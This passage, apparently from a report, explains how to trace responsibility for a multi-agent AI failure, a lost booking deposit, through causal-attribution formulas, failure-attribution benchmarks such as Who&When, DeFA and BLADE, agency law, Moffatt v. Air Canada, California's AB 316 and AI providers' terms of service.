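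The responsibility record contains the missing information, but people need a way to find the right entry. Each token should therefore include the identifier of the commitment it serves, or the log should store the token and identifier together. A user who saw an unexplained payment on a bank statement could then find out who had agreed to answer for it.

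## Tracing a failure to the agents responsible

A user who finds the right entry in the record knows which agent agreed to answer for a payment, but not whether that agent caused the loss. An investigator can find out in four steps:

1. Decide which outcome needs explaining.
2. Reconstruct the steps that led to it.
3. Ask of each step whether the outcome would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise.
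4. Compare the answers with the duties each agent had at the time.

Which agents a failure is traced to can depend on which outcome is examined. In the workshop example, the user has lost $1,000 and has no room on 12 March. If the payment agent had refused to send the deposit, the user would still have the money but not the room. The payment agent's action therefore made a difference to the lost money but not to the missing room.

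The fault may lie in the surrounding software rather than in an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling this out first, by changing one part of the set-up at a time and seeing whether the failure persists. For example, if the venue's booking form turns 12 March into 21 March for every agent that uses it, the error comes from the form, not from the venue agent misreading the date.

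### Finding the steps that mattered

In *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015), Datta, Garg and colleagues work out the second and third steps for computer security. They start with a log and a "prescribed program" (the steps a party was supposed to follow) for each party. They look for the shortest opening stretch of the log that is enough to reproduce the failure, then remove actions that only let others continue.

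In one example, a user logging in to a server asks three notaries whether the server's key is genuine and accepts the majority's answer. An attacker sends a false key, all three notaries vouch for it, and the user sends the password to the attacker. The user had to wait for all three replies, but any two false ones were enough for a majority. The method therefore identifies three separate causes, each with a different pair of notaries.

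The user's own action is part of each of these causes, although the user followed the prescribed program exactly. An agent can also break the rules without causing the failure. Datta and colleagues describe the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying, but the plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff failed to replace a part. An investigator therefore needs to look for causes and broken duties separately.

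### Degrees of responsibility

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when a candidate wins an election 11–0, because no single vote made a difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve the problem by allowing other things to change first. They define an agent's degree of responsibility as:

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on this agent alone. An agent that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, and then one more switch would change the winner.

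| Result | Other votes that must change first | Score of each majority voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

The five voters on the losing side of the 6–5 election score 0.

In the workshop, the deposit is lost if a wrong date reaches the venue and nobody catches it before the payment. The scores depend on how many mistakes were made and whether each was enough by itself:

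| Situation | Mistake | Other changes needed first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong date and two missed checks, either of which would have stopped the payment | The wrong date | 0 | 1 |
| | Each missed check | 0 | 1 |
| Two agents independently give the venue the wrong date, either date is enough, and one agent misses a check | Each wrong date | 1 | 1/2 |
| | The missed check | 0 | 1 |

The scores in the first situation add up to 3, so they can't be used as shares of a $1,000 bill. In the second situation, the agent that missed the check scores twice as much as either agent that supplied the wrong date, because the check alone would have saved the deposit, while correcting one date would not have helped with the other still wrong.

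The scores also depend on how the investigator describes what could have happened. Chockler and Halpern imagine two people, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. If the rocks hit together, each thrower scores 1/2. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy scores 0, and Suzy scores either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows that Billy might have missed. Likewise, if the venue acts on the first email it receives and ignores the second, the agent that sent the second scores 0 even though it made the same mistake.

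*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a more extreme case. One voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first may split those votes, the second could decide a tie, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the first must cast them all the same way, the second can never affect the result, so its degree of responsibility is 0.

### Why the score does not show who had a duty

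Suppose that the coordinating agent had kept the job of comparing the dates. The scores for the lost deposit would look like this:

| Party | What would have prevented the loss | Score | Recorded duty | Duty met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue agent | Entering 12 March | 1 | Book a room for 12 March | No |
| Coordinating agent | Comparing the dates | 1 | Compare the dates before the deposit goes out | No |
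| Payment agent | Refusing to pay | 1 | Send $1,000 to the venue on the booking | Yes |
| User | Not holding a workshop | 1 | None | – |

All four parties score 1, but only two of them broke a duty. The formula accounts for what depends on what, but not for duties. If the record showed that nobody had been assigned the comparison, the coordinating agent would still score 1 for not making it. The investigator would then have found an unassigned task, and would next ask who should have assigned it.

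The score also doesn't depend on what each agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a second measure, the degree of blame. This is the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before acting. Suppose one marksman in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live one. After they shoot, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each thought that everyone was equally likely to have the live bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

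Suppose the payment agent believed that one booking in 100 has a wrong date. Its degree of blame for the lost deposit is:

(0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 1) = 0.01

The coordinating agent may have believed the same, which would give it the same low figure. But Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may ask what someone should have known. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor would have believed after reading the medical literature and testing the patient. If the coordinating agent had compared the dates, as it was supposed to, it would have known the booking was wrong. By that standard, its blame for letting the payment go ahead is 1.

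The recorded duty therefore affects the answer by showing both which checks an agent had to make and what it would have learned by making them.

### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, distinguish three ways in which an agent can be responsible for an outcome:

| Kind | Test |
|---|---|
| Active | The agent's own actions made the outcome certain, whatever the others did |
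| Passive | With everyone else's actions unchanged, the agent could have prevented the outcome |
| Contributive | The agent belonged to a group whose actions made the outcome certain, and those actions would not have been enough without the agent's |

Nobody is responsible in any of these ways for an outcome that was inevitable.

Their main example is a junction with two self-driving cars. At each step, a car can move or wait, and the cars collide if both move into the junction at once. The first car doesn't know whether the second has already crossed. If it hasn't and both cars move, the first car is passively responsible for the collision, because it could have waited for one step. It is not actively responsible, because the second car could also have prevented the collision by waiting. But if both cars wait throughout, the first car is actively responsible for its failure to cross, since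 nothing the second car does could get it across.

Contributive responsibility covers cases that active and passive responsibility miss. Suppose three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man is actively responsible, because he could not have pushed the car off alone, and none is passively responsible, because the other two would have managed without him. All three are contributively responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each man a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

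In the workshop case, the venue, coordinating and payment agents are all passively responsible for the lost deposit. Not even the venue agent is actively responsible, because the coordinating agent could have caught the mistake. Parker and colleagues prove that every outcome that was not inevitable has at least one contributively responsible agent. Testing for contributive responsibility therefore avoids the gaps that can appear when a group makes a decision and no agent is responsible for the outcome, but it may pick out too many agents to help much in choosing whom to question.

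Parker and colleagues call responsibility "agentive" if the agent also knew what its actions would or might lead to. For active responsibility to be agentive, the outcome must have been certain in every starting situation the agent considered possible. The first car meets this condition if it never moves, because it then fails to cross wherever the second car is.

For passive and contributive responsibility, the agent only has to have considered the outcome possible. In Parker and colleagues' model, agents always consider the actual outcome possible, because they know what everyone is able to do and never rule out the true situation. A lack of knowledge therefore excuses nobody. The payment agent is as responsible as before, since any payment might be for a wrong booking. Parker and colleagues suggest that a better test would require the outcome to seem reasonably likely to the agent, but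 their model has no probabilities. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which was 0.01 for the payment agent, handles this case better.

An agent can also use these definitions to choose a plan before it acts. Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent chooses a plan that can't make it passively responsible for failure, the team will succeed whenever success is possible, even if the agents can't communicate. But such a plan may not exist. At the junction, any plan in which the first car moves could end in a collision, since the second might move at the same time. The first car can rule out responsibility for a collision only by waiting forever, but then it is responsible for never crossing.

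### Groups that could have prevented the outcome

In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) trace outcomes to groups of agents instead of individuals. A group is responsible if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, given what its members knew, and no smaller group within it had such a strategy.

In their example, four leaders drop pills into a king's wine. N adds 1 gram of a poison and E adds 3, then W adds 3 grams of its antidote and S adds 5. A gram of one cancels a gram of the other, but a surplus of 4 grams of either kills. The king dies because 4 grams of antidote are left over. No leader could have saved him alone, because none knew what the others were doing. The responsible groups are N and S, E and S, W and S, and the three leaders N, E and W together.

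Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility within these groups using a method based on the Shapley value, a standard measure of how much each member adds to a group. If the leaders join one at a time in a random order, S completes a group able to save the king whenever S joins second or third, which happens in half of all orders. The ordinary Shapley calculation therefore gives S 1/2 and each of the other three 1/6.

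For the lost deposit, several agents would each form a responsible group on their own. The payment agent is one of them, since it could have refused to pay. But an agent that could have prevented a loss did not necessarily have a duty to do so, which is why the investigator still needs the record.

### Dividing responsibility along a chain

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, April 2026) offers a way to divide responsibility among the agents in a delegation chain. Each delegation has a degree α, the fraction of the decision that passes to the delegatee. At 0, the delegatee only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. The framework would learn to lower α when a task becomes riskier.

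For a chain of k delegatees, the share of agent j is what reached it, multiplied by what it kept:

wⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × ... × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

The last agent keeps everything that reaches it, so its share is α₁ × α₂ × ... × αₖ. Suppose the user delegates to the coordinating agent with a degree of 0.9, the coordinating agent to the venue agent with 0.8, and the venue agent to the payment agent with 0.5:

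| Agent | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| Venue agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 |
| Payment agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |

Sun states that the shares always add up to 1, but these add up to 0.9. Writing out the sum shows why:

(α₁ − α₁α₂) + (α₁α₂ − α₁α₂α₃) + α₁α₂α₃ = α₁

The formula assigns no responsibility to the party that started the chain. To fix this, that party should get 1 − α₁, which is 0.1 for the user in this example.

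Full delegation is a more serious problem. If every α is 1, the payment agent gets a share of 1 and everyone above it gets 0. The coordinating agent could escape all responsibility for the date by handing over the booking without review, even though the lack of review helped cause the loss of the deposit. In commercial law, by contrast, a party that delegates a duty remains bound by it by default.

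The shares also don't depend on what went wrong, so they would be the same whether the venue agent misread the date or the payment agent sent the money to a stranger. Sun proves an upper limit on any one agent's share, but it is too loose to be useful. With three agents and a largest α of 0.9, the limit is 0.999.

Sun proposes experiments but reports no results. The degrees may still be useful to an investigator as a record of how much freedom each agent had, which helps show whether it could have acted otherwise, but they should not be the basis for deciding who pays.

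### Getting a program to find the mistake

Searching logs by hand takes a long time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts examined 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. The work took about 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before they discussed them.

The result is a data set called Who&When. For each failure, a program must name the agent and the step responsible for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest counts. In the first tests, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a program can pick the wrong step and still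 name the right agent, which is partly why naming the agent is easier.

Some later studies score the same failures differently. *Aegis* (2025) labels each failure with the agent and the kind of error, instead of the step. Its scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both wrong answers and missed ones. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a comparison under this protocol that included their own responsibility-centred mechanism, RCM:

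| System | Agent | Kind of error | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCM with GPT-5.4 | 66.3 | 23.9 | 14.7 |
| RCM with Qwen3-4B | 54.9 | 10.9 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 11.9 | 7.3 |
| o3 | 53.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 53.1 | 11.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without that training | 37.9 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

The comparison does not include GPT-5.4 without RCM, so the model itself may account for much of the lead. Qwen3-4B gives better evidence for the mechanism, since with RCM it did much better than the larger Qwen3-8B did without training. But even the best system rarely got both the agent and the kind of error right.

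Newer methods are much better at finding the step that caused a failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards through the map. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, a second overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the team gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA picked step 16, as the human experts had.

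Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) argue in *BLADE* that tracing a failure requires more than knowing where information came from. Their program maps how information flowed and also checks selected handovers to see whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. The map alone gave mixed results. Adding the checks raised accuracy in finding the faulty step by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on each of four sets of failures.

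Both studies also used Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, so they are not comparable with the F1 scores above.

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 reading the whole log at once | Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
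| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| BLADE | Natural failures of the Magentic-One team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | Inserted failures of the Magentic-One team | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The first two rows use the same language model, so the gain of almost 35 points in finding the step comes from DeFA's method. The last two rows involve the same design of agent team, but BLADE found the step far more often when researchers had inserted the error, so the lower figures are the better guide to real failures. Run length may explain part of the difference, since BLADE's accuracy on the inserted failures fell from 78.8% in runs with four to seven agent steps to 56.1% in longer ones. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot. Guo and colleagues found that the original records revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 Magentic-One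 runs, so a program could have found it without diagnosing the failure. They removed the revealing fields before testing.

### From a likely step to a finding

Another way to check a proposed cause is to rerun part of the job. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent redo one step and measures how much the range of outcomes changes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) counts a diagnosis as correct if the proposed repair works when the run is repeated, but notes that a working repair may not correct the earliest cause. In the workshop case, the deposit would be saved in a replay where the coordinating agent compares the dates, and also in one where the venue agent enters 12 March.

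Who&When would identify only the venue agent as responsible, because its rule is to count the earliest decisive error. This is reasonable for someone repairing the software, but it would clear the coordinating agent, which broke a duty to the user. Missed checks are also hard to find in a log because there is no event to record. DeFA looks for omitted actions, but it must still choose one recorded step and the agent that performed it.

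Programs are more reliable at finding patterns of error than at diagnosing single failures. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the Magentic-One failures, all three of their early methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, although they were usually wrong about individual steps. A user could reasonably use such a program to decide whether to keep a venue agent after 100 bookings, but not to decide who is responsible for one lost deposit.

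For a single loss, the program can suggest where to look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a reviewer accept the suggestion, revise it or decline to decide, and that the record keep the program's suggestion separate from the reviewer's signed finding. Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 of their failed runs with BLADE cost about $1.90.

For the workshop, the program would probably propose the venue agent's booking on 8 February. The reviewer should accept that and add the coordinating agent's failure to make the comparison. Under the signed finding, the venue agent would then be responsible to the coordinating agent for the wrong date, and the coordinating agent would be responsible to the user for failing to catch it.

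## Ending the chain at a person or organisation that can answer

The coordinating agent has no money of its own to repay the $1,000. The user therefore needs a legal person to turn to, and the agents' records may not name one.

### Whether software can be answerable

Chopra and Singh reserve accountability for legal persons because a person or company is free to break a promise, and others may call them to account for it. Software is only the means through which they deal with one another. For example, a firm that trades on a stock exchange answers to the exchange for every order its trading system sends, even if no employee saw it.

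In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. Fenoglio argues that making a commitment means holding a position among parties who can challenge and sanction one another. A model can produce the sentence "I will book the room" without holding such a position, and making the model more capable does not change this. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give software that position.

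Cranefield and Oren think software agents can give accounts, demand them and improve as a result. The supply robot in their earthquake scenario explained its detour to the operator and received a new rule about old maps. They also expect a well-designed agent to prioritise tasks it may have to account for, since this helps it avoid sanctions.

Both sides could agree that the robot's explanation was useful, but they disagree about whether it amounts to accountability or only informs the people who are accountable. Cranefield and Oren cite a distinction from Fox, who writes on transparency in public institutions. Accountability is "soft" if somebody can demand answers, and "hard" if somebody can also impose sanctions or compensation. Software can take part in soft accountability, but a person or organisation has to pay any compensation that hard accountability requires.

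### Explaining, correcting and paying

An answerable party may need to do three things, and software is better at some than others:

| What the party must do | What software can do | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Give an account from its trace, which the account-taker should check | The venue agent reports that it entered 21 March |
| Correct | Put things right within its authority | The coordinating agent looks for a room on 12 March |
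| Bear a sanction or pay | Lose work or permissions, but not pay with its own money | The user drops the venue agent and is still $1,000 short |

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, put most weight on the first two. They use agency law, the law about people who act on behalf of others, as a list of harms to avoid. But they argue against applying it directly to AI agents, because incentives and penalties don't keep software in line as they do people. They would rather use the interfaces through which an agent places orders to limit what it can do. They also want explanations that help users prevent or reverse an agent's actions. If the coordinating agent had shown the user the booking date before the payment, the user could have stopped the payment.

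Sanctions on software can still be worthwhile. Taking work away from an unreliable venue agent protects the next booking, and a program designed to keep a high rating may behave differently after a low one. But neither effect compensates the user. An agent could pay claims from a fund set up for that purpose, but the money would still come from a person or company.

### Why a hospital answers for a nurse

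In Chopra and Singh's example of the leaked patient records, it makes sense for the hospital to answer to the patient because it can restrict access to its records and pay compensation, while the nurse who caused the harm may be unable to do either. Similarly, a customer who loses an internet connection may hold the network provider accountable even if an outside attacker caused the fault.

The patient can complain to the hospital without knowing which nurse leaked the information. The hospital will want to find out, so that it can prevent another leak, but it must answer to the patient even if it never does. An organisation can therefore be held accountable for an action even when no one can trace who took it.

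Tracing is not enough either. Chopra and Singh mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden disturbance in US stock markets. Investigators identified a complex pattern of trading as the possible cause, but did not find that any firm had broken a rule. A trace can also lead to the wrong party. If Alice gets Bob to act for her to keep her name out of the log, the log leads to Bob, but Alice is still accountable and may face a heavier sanction for acting in bad faith.

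According to Chopra and Singh, accountability is meaningless if the account-taker cannot observe the matter in question. This is another reason to show the user the booking confirmation and the receipt, since an apology alone would not let them judge what the company did.

### Agents and sub-agents in law

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts for another. The Indian Contract Act of 1872, in the text that India Code publishes, contains unusually clear rules about who is responsible for what, and to whom. Suppose a user hires an events company to arrange a workshop, and the events company brings in a booking company to find the room. The result depends on what the user had authorised:

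| What the events company did | Who answers to the user for the booking company's acts | Whether those acts bind the user |
|---|---|---|
| Used a sub-agent with authority | Events company | Yes |
| Used a sub-agent without authority | Events company | No |
| Named a separate agent for the user, with authority | Booking company | Yes |

In the first case, the booking company answers to the events company, and to the user only for fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. Under the workshop's accountability agreements, too, each agent answers to the one that gave it work. California Civil Code *§ 2022*, also from 1872, likewise provides that a "mere agent of an agent" is not, in that role, responsible to the party at the top.

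In the third case, the events company only has to choose the other agent as carefully as a prudent person would. The Act gives the example of a merchant whose client asks him to buy a ship. The merchant employs a surveyor with a good reputation, who carelessly chooses an unseaworthy ship. The surveyor, not the merchant, is responsible to the client for the loss. Before agreeing to such an arrangement, users should know that they may have to pursue a company they never chose.

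An agent must also follow its instructions, compensate for any loss if it does not, and provide accounts on request. An events company that received a request for 12 March but booked 21 March would therefore owe the user the $1,000.

The Act separates the power to act for someone from responsibility to that person. A child can act as an agent in dealings with outsiders but is not responsible to the adult who sent her. Similarly, an AI agent can place an order for its user but can't compensate the user if the order is wrong.

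In common law, only a person or an organisation with legal rights and duties can be an agent, as DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. A program is a tool of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer may escape liability by arguing that an employee went off on a "frolic" of his own, but a user cannot make the same argument about a malfunctioning program, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction.

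The rules on sub-agents therefore apply between companies, not between their programs. If the user personally runs all four agents in the workshop, the user is legally one person using four tools, and none of the agents is a sub-agent.

### What an outsider may rely on

The venue also needs to know whose booking it has accepted. DeMott describes an old case in which a record company authorised its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on the takings from each recital. The agent offered the usual unconditional pay. The court held the company liable because the singers had no reason to suspect that the agent's authority was limited. Similarly, a venue that receives an ordinary booking for 21 March has no reason to suspect that the user wanted 12 March.

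An outsider's belief that an agent has authority must still be reasonable. In another case, a seller handed over old railway wagons worth about $116,000 to a man with an email address at a company's domain. His cheque bounced, and the seller sued that company. The court rejected the claim because an email address does not show that its holder is authorised to buy wagons. An email address would be similarly weak evidence that an AI agent is authorised to book a venue.

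Newer laws deal with contracts that programs make. Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* shows that in Ohio, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, wrote the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) as a template for national laws. The model law attributes a program's action to the person who uses the program for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure. A party can't reject the attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

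In a delegation chain, people could dispute who "uses" the venue agent. The customer benefits from it but may not know it exists. The events company chose it and sent it the request, so the company seems to have the better claim to be its user, unless it was openly acting for the customer.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline came close to arguing that its chatbot should answer for itself. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But under the policy on the page it linked to, customers could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused a refund.

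Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected this and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

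To win his claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the answer was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the answer. Rivers found all three, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

A small-claims decision carries little weight as precedent, and the airline defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and never produced the contract terms it relied on. The case involved only one chatbot on one company's website, so it does not settle who must answer for a mistake that passes between several companies' agents.

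Some businesses accept responsibility without a ruling. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who used AI tools for customer service and honoured the prices the tools had quoted by mistake.

### New law and guidance in 2026

Under California Civil Code *§ 1714.46* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The section comes from the bill AB 316 and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

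The section removes a defence but does not make anyone liable. The injured party must still prove their case. According to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Each company in a delegation chain can therefore still blame the next one.

A company that can't argue that its agent acted on its own may still argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) notes that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers could not foresee. The foreseeability argument should be weak when an agent misreads a date, because wrong dates are an obvious risk in booking a room.

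England has new guidance instead of a new statute. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI, which it summarises in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Freshfields explains that the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so the law must allocate responsibility among people and organisations. The taskforce thinks existing contract and tort law can do this in most cases.

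According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version of the UKJT Legal Statement includes more on non-delegable duties, for which a party remains liable even after giving the work to somebody else. The statement does not bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), so a judge could still disagree with it.

### Who answers under the terms of service

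A contract can assign a loss to a different party than the general law would. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined the contracts for nine AI coding tools. Two researchers independently read 14 documents, including terms of service and acceptable-use policies, in the versions available on 12 February 2026. They classified clauses as dealing with ownership, responsibility and liability, data, or delegated use, and discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

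The usual arrangement was that users own what the tool produces and bear responsibility for it. The providers put this in different ways:

| Provider | What the terms require or limit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users must evaluate output, with human review where appropriate |
| GitHub | Users must make sure suggestions do not break the law or infringe others' rights |
| Anthropic | Use is at the user's own risk, and total liability is at most $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater |
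| Replit | Users must cover losses that their use causes the company |
| JetBrains | Users must cover claims about their inputs and outputs |

Some terms also protect customers. OpenAI covers business customers against certain claims about output, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

Treude observes that these contracts treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of its user's intent, however much the agent did on its own. A developer who accepts one suggested line therefore has the same kind of responsibility as one whose agent rewrites a whole program overnight.

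The sample is small, and the evidence is weaker for Amazon's tool, whose document is a service-level agreement from 2023 that Treude does not quote in the findings. Treude also studied what the contracts say, not whether courts would enforce them. Someone harmed who never agreed to these terms, such as a customer of the developer's company, may still be able to sue the provider.

### Answering for steps the user could not see

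It can be fair for a user to answer to an outsider, such as a venue, for something the user never saw. The user set the agents to work and would have benefited if they had succeeded, while the venue had no part in choosing them. If users could disown every step they had not seen, they could keep the good bookings and reject the bad ones, and would have a reason to check their agents' work as little as possible.

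The Indian Contract Act covers a similar case, in which someone acts for another person without authority. The other person may adopt the act afterwards, but must then accept the whole transaction. But the adoption is invalid if that person's knowledge of the facts was materially defective. A user who thanked the coordinating agent for an unauthorised booking before learning its date would not have adopted it.

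It is harder to justify leaving the user with the whole loss. Treude points out that the terms rely on users being able to check an agent's output, although checking becomes harder as agents do more. The user in the workshop could have read one booking confirmation, but could hardly have checked every message between four agents. Under Baldoni and colleagues' test for a sound account, the user should have to explain those messages only if entitled to question whoever sent them.

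The hospital can answer to the patient because it trains and supervises the nurse. A user does not train or supervise the venue agent, so the company that runs the agent is more like the hospital. A user who pays the venue should therefore be able to get an explanation and repayment from the company that controlled the faulty step. Terms that put every loss on the user create what Sommerville calls responsibility without authority.

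It would still be fair for the user to bear at least part of the loss if the coordinating agent had shown them the date and they had approved it without reading it, or if they had switched off the date check.

### Who could answer for the lost deposit

Suppose an events company runs the coordinating agent, a booking company runs the venue agent, and a payments company runs the payment agent. The user asked for 12 March, and the venue had no reason to doubt the booking for 21 March.

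| Rule | Who could answer for the $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Chopra and Singh | The events company, to the user, if it committed to arranging the workshop |
| Cranefield and Oren | The agents, for an explanation and a correction, though somebody else would have to supply the money |
| Indian law, authorised sub-agent | The events company, to the user, and the booking company, to the events company |
| Indian law, unauthorised sub-agent | The events company, to both the user and the venue |
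| Indian law, separately named agent | The booking company, to the user |
| UNCITRAL model law | Whoever used the venue agent is bound by the booking, but other law decides who bears the loss |
| Air Canada ruling | The events company, if its agent told the user the date was right, the user reasonably relied on this, and the company had been careless |
| AB 316 | Any company against which the user can prove a case, and none can plead that its agent acted autonomously |
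| English legal statement | Whichever company broke its contract or a duty of care |
| Terms like those Treude examined | Mostly the user |

The events company is the best candidate under most of these rules. It dealt with the user, received the correct date and chose the booking company. After repaying the user, it could try to recover the $1,000 from the booking company, which entered the wrong date. The payments company would probably not have to pay, since it sent the right amount to the right venue.

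The contract could change the result. If the events company's terms had a liability cap like Anthropic's and the user had paid $20 for the service, the user could recover at most $100, assuming a court enforced the cap. The user would lose the other $900, even though the events company was responsible for the mistake.

If the user ran all four agents personally, there would be no events company to repay the loss, so the user would have to bear it or prove a claim against a developer, perhaps for a fault in the software. Before the user hands over the $6,000, the responsibility record should therefore name the person or company behind each agent and state any limit on what that party will pay.
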